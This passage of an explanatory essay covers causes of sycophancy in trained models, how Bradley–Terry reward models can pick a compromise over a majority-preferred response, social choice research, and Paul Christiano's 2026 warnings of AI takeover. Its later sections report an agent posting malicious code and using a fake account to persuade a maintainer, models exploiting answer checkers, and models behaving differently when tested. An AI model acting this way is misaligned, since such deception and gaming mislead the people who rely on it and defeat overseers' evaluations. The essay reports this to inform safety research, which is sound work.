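Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other causes. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Training with automated judges can also raise it if the judges' instructions stress values such as empathy. A small model trained this way agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose judges' instructions played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

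### Whose preferences count

Developers must also decide what to do when labellers disagree, as they often do. Casper and colleagues object that current methods treat this disagreement as random error, so the majority's preference prevails.

Even a response that most people prefer to each alternative may not get the highest score. Suppose five people rank three responses. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If each person compares every pair once, A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But B wins seven of its ten comparisons, and A wins only six. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their total wins, so the reward model would give B the highest score. Without C, A would have come first.

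B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But a developer who uses the standard formula has chosen this voting rule, perhaps without realizing it.

Social choice theory, which economists and philosophers developed to study how groups make decisions, deals with this kind of problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper mostly by university researchers, argued that the theory should help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. The paper noted that computer scientists had held a regular workshop on social choice since 2006, but that few had applied the theory to modern AI systems.

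Two years later there was enough work for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). One approach is to state what a fair rule should do, such as ranking first any response that a majority prefers to each alternative, and then prove when an alignment method fails to do it.

This research shows academics bringing their own expertise to alignment, not just improving a company's method. But it addresses a different part of the problem than Christiano's list does. A fair voting rule helps when people disagree about what they want, but it doesn't help when they have all misjudged the answer.

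### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible.

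Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a temporary fix, because training gives AI systems an incentive to score well and doesn't teach them to genuinely help people. Christiano's example was a British government test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete its task, then used a fake account to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable.

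The concern about scores also applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model can exploit gaps in the program that checks its answers. Academics who moved from preference learning to reasoning models therefore still face the problem.

Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. This weakens his 2023 argument that researchers can learn how a method fails by building systems and watching them, because a system that behaves differently under test could hide those failures.

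Christiano still expects that better graders, and fixes for the ways models exploit their rewards, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to the podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Academic work on over-optimization and sycophancy can help improve graders, but it helps less with systems whose work nobody can check, because most of these experiments measured failure against a judge or answer the researchers already trusted.
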